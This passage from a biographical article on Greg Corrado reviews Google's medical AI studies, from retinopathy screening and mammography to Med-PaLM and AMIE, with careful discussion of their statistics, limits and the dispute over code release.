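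Meanwhile, the retinopathy software was moving toward use in clinics. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues ran it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening program. Its sensitivity for disease that needed referral was 97 percent, against 74 percent for the program's human graders. Its specificity was slightly lower than theirs, at 96 percent against 98.

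These were gradable photographs that the program had already collected. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the software with patients at eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses. Corrado was not one of the seven authors. The nurses needed help reading the photographs. Beede and colleagues found that the nurses' ability to do so varied, and that most felt able to spot the disease but not to judge how severe it was.

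The problems came from the conditions in which the network was used. The software rejects photographs it can't grade reliably, and in the first six months it rejected 21 percent of 1,838. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, so the pictures came out dim. A patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist somewhere else on another day, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. The photographs also had to travel to a remote server, and slow internet connections kept patients waiting. A sensitivity figure calculated only from gradable photographs doesn't reflect any of these problems.

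A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), tested the software live. The software's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for the retina specialists who checked the same patients, and specificity was nearly equal. The researchers still warned that anyone introducing such a system has to plan for local conditions and workflows.

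The largest test was in India. Aravind Eye Hospitals began working with Google and its sister company Verily in 2018, and by the time of the 2025 paper the software, now called ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), had screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. Brant and colleagues, with Corrado eighth of 18 authors, checked its performance on photographs drawn at random about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023. The final sample covered 4,537 patients from 45 sites. Three American ophthalmologists, from a pool of 20, graded each photograph.

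For severe or proliferative disease, ARDA's sensitivity was 97.0 percent and its specificity 96.4 percent. Yet only 50.7 percent of its positive results were correct. This last number is the positive predictive value, and it is low because severe disease is rare. Take 10,000 patients with gradable photographs. At the 3.7 percent rate in the study, 370 have severe disease, and the software catches 359 of them. The other 9,630 do not have it, but 3.6 percent of them, or 347, test positive anyway. That makes 706 positive results, of which 359 are right:

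$$\frac{359}{359 + 347} \approx 51\%$$

The same arithmetic makes negative results very reliable, and 99.9 percent of them were correct. Positive results are more likely to be correct when the condition is more common. Sight-threatening disease, which also includes swelling at the center of the retina, affected 10.1 percent of the patients. ARDA's specificity for it was slightly lower, at 94.9 percent, but 67.9 percent of the positive results were still correct.

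False positives matter less here because a patient without severe disease may have moderate disease, which also calls for a referral. ARDA graded four patients with severe disease as moderate, but all four still got a referral because the clinics refer moderate cases too. From these rates, Brant and colleagues estimate that the program has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease since 2019.

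There are reasons for some caution about the headline figures. The study kept only photographs on which all three graders agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. Rejected photographs were still a problem, as they had been in Thailand. ARDA judged 20.9 percent ungradable, compared with 13.1 percent for the ophthalmologists. Among patients over 60 the rate was about a third. The study also did not track how many patients saw a specialist after referral or kept their sight. Even so, companies rarely publish checks of this kind once their product is in use, and Brant and colleagues urged all makers of medical AI to do so.

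### Mammography

The second line of work concerned mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, trained a system of three networks to estimate the chance of cancer. They tested it on past mammograms from Britain and the United States, using later records to determine who had cancer. Compared with the original readings, the system cut false positives by 5.7 percentage points and missed cancers by 9.4 points in the American data. In the British data, the reductions were 1.2 and 2.7 points. In a separate comparison on American cases, it also did better than each of six radiologists. The paper lists most of its 31 authors alphabetically, so Corrado's ninth place does not show what he contributed.

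He took a more visible part in the dispute that followed. In October 2020 *Nature* published *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, an objection by a large group of scientists (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, 2020). They said that nobody outside Google could check the results, because McKinney and colleagues had released neither the code nor the trained networks, but they did not say the results were wrong. The written description was also not enough to rebuild the system. It omitted the step size and length of training for two of the three networks, and it gave no settings for the random changes the team had made to the training images.

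Google's team had said that the code depended too much on internal tools to be released. Corrado had given much the same reason for never releasing DistBelief. Haibe-Kains and colleagues answered that the company could still publish the code for people to read, along with small artificial examples. If privacy prevented a general release of the data, a few independent investigators could get access to verify the analysis. Without such steps, they wrote, the paper was "a promotion of a closed technology".

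The journal credits Corrado and six others with writing and revising the reply. They supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They pointed out that any researcher could apply for the British images, their largest source of data, and that another group had already published results based on them. The American images belonged to a hospital system and were not theirs to share. Most of the code built on software that Google had already made public, and they thought the rest had "scant scientific value".

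They refused to release the trained networks. They argued that regulators treat such software as a medical device, so people could misuse a copy that no regulator had approved. Attackers might also be able to recover information about the patients in the training data. They also argued that developing medical technology has to remain financially sustainable.

The critics were right about the missing settings, and the reply's argument about the hospital's data is fair. The safety argument is a reason not to release the networks to everyone, but it doesn't rule out letting a few outside scientists test them under supervision, and the reply contained no such offer. The argument also doesn't apply to the training code, which can't be used to diagnose anyone. Researchers could repeat the general approach on the British images but couldn't check the system that had beaten the radiologists.

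The reply called the 2020 system "an initial proof of concept" and promised extensive testing before clinical use. One such test began the next year, under Sarah Friedewald, a radiologist at Northwestern University. *Triaging Mammography with Artificial Intelligence* (Friedewald, Sieniek and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which aimed to reduce delays in follow-up. Many American centers can't read a mammogram before the woman leaves, so she may wait weeks for further images if something looks suspicious. In the trial, AI picked out the mammograms most likely to show cancer, so that a radiologist could read them and the woman could have any further tests during the same visit. Corrado was 27th of the paper's 30 authors.

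The trial enrolled 1,000 women between March 2021 and May 2022 and randomly assigned them to this arrangement or to normal care. The final analysis covered 463 women in the AI group and 392 in the normal-care group. With normal care, women who needed more imaging waited an average of 25.6 days for it, and those who needed a biopsy waited an average of 55.9 days for a diagnosis. The AI group's average waits were 6.4 and 16.8 days shorter, reductions of 25 and 30 percent. The true reductions could be much smaller, since the lower confidence limits were 0.3 and 5.1 days. The AI had prioritized every woman who turned out to have breast cancer, but there were probably only a handful of cases among 1,000 women having routine screening.

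The trial measured waiting times. It did not test whether AI reads mammograms better than radiologists, or whether women with cancer lived longer because of earlier diagnosis. The AI group got both the software and a radiologist who would read some mammograms during the visit. A center with enough radiologists could read every mammogram during the visit without AI. To isolate the software's effect, the researchers would have needed a third group in which women were chosen at random for same-visit readings.

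*Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (2026), by another team, reports a far bigger effect from a similar arrangement, with the time to biopsy falling by 87 percent. That figure covers only women with cancer whom the software had moved to the front of the line, while Friedewald and colleagues averaged over everyone in the AI group who needed a biopsy. The 2026 team also took its comparison patients from other days instead of assigning women at random, so differences between the days may account for some of the larger effect.

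## Medical language models, public views and present role, 2022 to 2026

In December 2022 a Google team that included Corrado introduced Med-PaLM, which answers medical questions in ordinary sentences, unlike the software for eye photographs and mammograms, which recognizes patterns in pictures. To build it, the team adapted a general large language model to medicine using a small set of example answers from clinicians.

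### From exam questions to consultations

Corrado co-authored the papers on Med-PaLM and its successor, Med-PaLM 2. The researchers tested Med-PaLM partly on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM scored about 67 percent and was the first AI system to pass. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5 percent in 2023.

Med-PaLM 2 had a stronger base model, further training on medical material, and new ways of answering questions. In one of these, ensemble refinement, the model generates several answers with their reasoning, then uses them all to produce a final answer. Suppose three of five attempts pick answer B, while the other two pick D because the patient takes a drug that rules out B. A majority vote would return B, but the model can use the reasoning about the drug to choose D. In another method, chain of retrieval, the model looks up relevant documents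 and revises its draft to fit them.

Exam questions supply the relevant facts and include a correct option, which real questions may not do, so the team also asked physicians to compare Med-PaLM 2's long answers with those written by other physicians. The physicians preferred the model's answers on eight of nine criteria. In a pilot with real medical questions, specialists preferred the model's answers to generalists' answers 65 percent of the time, but they liked other specialists' answers best. They rated the model's answers as safe as the physicians'. All of these results are doctors' opinions of written answers, and no patient acted on the answers.

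Google's next system, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), has to work out what to ask, as a doctor does. It interviews the patient by text chat and then suggests diagnoses. The team trained it largely on simulated consultations. The model played both doctor and patient, an automated critic suggested improvements, and the team then trained the model on the improved conversations. This let the researchers cover many more diseases and situations than they had real transcripts for.

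Corrado is a co-author of *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, the 2025 *Nature* paper that compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians. Trained actors played the patients in 159 scenarios from Canada, Britain and India. They had typed consultations with both AMIE and a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, which covered areas such as history-taking, treatment plans and empathy, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

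The study shows that AMIE was better at text consultations with actors, but the text format makes it hard to draw conclusions about ordinary medicine. Language models always work by text, while few doctors see patients that way. A doctor in a chat window can't examine anyone, notice that a patient looks pale, or hear that they are short of breath. The 32 measures also describe the same conversations, so a system that writes fuller and more courteous replies could score higher on many of them at once. In August 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) announced that AMIE could now hold consultations by live video, though again in simulated settings.

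Corrado co-wrote a second 2025 *Nature* paper, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, which tested whether AMIE helps doctors with hard cases. McDuff and colleagues gave 20 clinicians 302 such cases from published reports. Two clinicians read each case and listed possible diagnoses, first without help and then with either search engines and standard references or those tools plus AMIE.

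| Who made the list | Right diagnosis among the top ten |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 33.6 to 36.1 percent |
| Clinicians with search | 44.4 percent |
| Clinicians with search and AMIE | 51.7 percent |
| AMIE alone | 59.1 percent |

The clinicians did better with AMIE's help, but still worse than AMIE alone. If they had copied its list, they would have included the right diagnosis in about 22 more of the 302 cases. The cases were unusual, and another doctor had already gathered and written up the facts, so the results don't show how the same clinicians would do with a patient in front of them.

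Corrado also co-authored *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching* (2025). The team trained a version of Google's Gemini model to interpret daily data from wearable devices. It scored 79 percent on exam questions in sleep medicine and 88 percent in fitness, compared with 76 and 71 percent for a sample of experts. On 857 case studies based on real people's data, its fitness advice was about as good as the experts', and the team reported that its sleep advice was better than the ordinary Gemini model's.

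### AMIE with real patients

Testing of AMIE moved to a real clinic in 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at a large primary care practice in Boston. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, and Google announced the publication in Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). Corrado is not among the March 2026 preprint's 48 authors.

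The system also differed from the one in the 2025 papers. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no special medical training, only detailed instructions that led it through phases such as taking a history and checking its summary with the patient. Halfway through, the researchers switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow.

Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat live and spoke with the patient afterwards to correct any mistakes. The patient's own doctor then received the transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Of the 114 people who started a chat, 100 finished it, and 98 of those went to their appointment.

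The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds. That is encouraging, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out a rare danger. If 3 percent of such conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 100. The preprint mentions three occasions when a supervisor clarified or corrected something, including one when AMIE told a patient that a past operation was still to come. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), supervisors corrected or added to as many as six conversations. One doctor later rated a conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and made the patient anxious.

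Eight weeks later, three physicians reviewed the patients' records to settle on a final diagnosis. AMIE's first suggestion matched it in 56 percent of cases, one of its top three in 75 percent, and one of its top seven in 90 percent. These figures are partly circular. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the reviewers had to rely on the judgment of doctors who had access to AMIE's list. For the 46 patients with a confirming test, AMIE's accuracy was still high, though it tended to be lower than for the rest.

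Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the doctors' without knowing which were which. They rated them similar in overall quality and safety, but thought the doctors' plans were more practical and better value for money. The doctors had the advantage of seeing the patient, and many had also read AMIE's transcript, so their opinions weren't all independent of AMIE's.

Doctors who had read the transcript and returned a survey found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits. In another 16 surveys, the doctor hadn't had a chance to read it. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether AMIE improved the visits. Google's parent company paid for the study, as Live Well News points out.

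The sample also left out many of the people who might use such a tool. Patients needed a computer rather than just a phone, and had to speak English as their main language. The researchers excluded people with emergencies, known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients.

Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, objected in Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* that a study with a doctor watching every chat can't show how safe AMIE would be without that supervision. The researchers agree, writing that their evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

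### Corrado's views on medical AI

Casey Ross profiled Corrado for the health news site STAT in March 2022 under the headline "Humility over hype". In 2023 Corrado explained his views at length on *Being Human in the Age of AI*, a podcast from GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company. He starts from the idea that health care is people caring for people, and that AI should support and extend what they can do for each other.

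Corrado doesn't think any system can be free of bias for every possible use. He thinks developers should pick a use, such as reading screening mammograms, and measure whether the system serves different patients equally well for that use. Machine learning works by imitation, he told the hosts, so a system can repeat whatever is in the old records, including unfairness in who was treated and how. His first remedy is to compare the people in the training data with the people the system will serve, and fill the gaps.

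For Corrado, robustness concerns how a system behaves when a case is unlike the ones it learned from. He wants developers to keep monitoring their systems after release, much as makers of medical devices do. Google's repeated checks of its eye disease software in India are a good example, and the dim photographs in Thai clinics show why such monitoring matters.

In *Closing the AI generalisation gap* (2025), Rikhye, Loh, Corrado and colleagues tested a skin disease network on 2,500 cases from clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its top three predictions included the right condition for 74 percent of the photographs taken by clinicians and 71 percent of those sent in by patients. Dermatologists scored 79 and 87 percent respectively. The researchers found no link between the network's errors and patients' demographics, but the network did worse on certain groups of conditions. When they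 resampled the cases to match the mix of conditions in the network's development data, its scores rose to 84 and 79 percent. A developer who compared only the patients' age, sex and ethnicity would have missed this problem. Corrado's advice to GV allows for it, since he said to look for missing conditions as well as missing populations.

Corrado distinguishes transparency from explainability. Transparency means people can find out how a system works in general: what data went into it, what it is for and how well it performs. Doctors need this information to use a tool sensibly. Critics of Google's 2020 mammography paper wanted more than this. A company could meet Corrado's standard and still be the only one able to test its system. The GV hosts didn't ask him about that dispute.

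Explainability concerns a single case. If a system flags a chest X-ray, the radiologist should be able to ask what looks suspicious, and the system should point to the spot and describe what is unusual about it. Corrado thinks a list of the billions of calculations behind the result would be useless to a doctor. In 2023 he saw some security in having a separate program analyze the main system's conclusions, but he expected conversation to prevail because users could then ask for kinds of explanation that designers had not planned for.

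However, a fluent explanation may have little to do with how the system reached its answer. Corrado says users can look at the evidence and decide whether an answer satisfies them. That works when a radiologist can see the suspicious patch on the image, but less well when the evidence is a pattern no human knew about, as with predicting someone's age from a photograph of the retina.

Groundedness became a concern once AI began to produce language rather than just recognize patterns. Corrado uses the term to mean that a system sticks to the facts of the case and doesn't invent others. His example was drafting medical notes, which in 2023 he didn't trust generative AI to do without errors. He wanted users to be able to ask for references and trace each statement to its evidence. Med-PaLM 2's retrieval step was an attempt at something like this. AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation,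 which a human supervisor had to correct, is the kind of error he had in mind.

Corrado treats privacy as a trade-off, because a system needs data about people to serve them well. Asked about home monitoring for people with dementia, he replied that the only perfectly private system is no system at all. Someone who falls may want the device to alert a relative but not to send a video to half a dozen people at a hospital. He would let individuals choose such settings and switch monitoring off when they like. Patients who used AMIE in Boston rated most aspects of their conversations favorably, but many were neutral on whether it would keep their information confidential and whether it was honest and trustworthy.

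Doctors often prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, and Corrado was surprised to find them just as ready to experiment with software. He had assumed they would use an AI tool only for its stated purpose, which he called naive, and now thinks developers must either support such experiments or build in checks that detect them. Patients can also take a system outside its limits. In the Boston study, two people booked appointments for one complaint and then told AMIE about a different one, related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. The researchers had excluded both topics from the study, so they had to remove these patients.

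The results with difficult cases are harder to fit into his picture of AI as a trusted partner. Corrado told GV that the patient has to trust the doctor and the doctor has to trust the tools. More trust is an improvement only if people can tell when the tool is right. The clinicians in McDuff and colleagues' study apparently trusted AMIE too little, at least on those cases, since they would have done better to adopt its list. The Boston supervisors worried that doctors and patients would rely on it too heavily.

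Asked what to worry about over the next ten years, Corrado warned against people who "oversell or aggrandize" the technology before it is ready. He wanted open scientific measurement and a pace of change that people could absorb. In the same answer, he predicted that fair, affordable and widely available care would require AI. Corrado and Matias (2023) wrote in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* that AI has no greater opportunity to help society than in health care and medicine. The published evidence so far supports his caution better than his forecast. AMIE has done well with actors and written cases, but its one study in a clinic didn't test whether patients were better off.

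### His present role

The latest dated source for Corrado's position is Google's 2024 biography, which says that he "presently leads the Health AI division". GV had introduced him as Head of Health AI in August 2023. TEDMED's undated speaker page gives him the same title. His Google Research page still has a biography from the early days of Google Brain that calls him a senior research scientist.

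A March 2026 copy of an encyclopedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki describes Corrado's leadership of health AI in the past tense. That could reflect a change of job or loose wording. His name is on at least six papers from 2025, but papers often appear long after the work is done. One of them is about a mammography trial that had finished enrolling patients in 2022.

Other people have signed some of Google's more recent health announcements. Corrado and Yossi Matias wrote the company's review of its health research in February 2023, while Hassidim and Chou (2026) presented its work in March 2026 in *Google Research at The Check Up*. This is weak evidence about Corrado's present role, since many people at a large company can write a blog post. It does not establish that he has left Google or that he still runs the division.

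On August 5, Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Jeff Dean was leaving Google after 27 years to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Quoc Le, Google Brain's first intern and first author on the cat paper, went with him. Google's parent company is a founding investor and will supply computing power. Andrew Ng left in Google Brain's second year, so if Corrado still works at Google, he would be the last of Google Brain's three founders there. Nolan's article does not mention Corrado.
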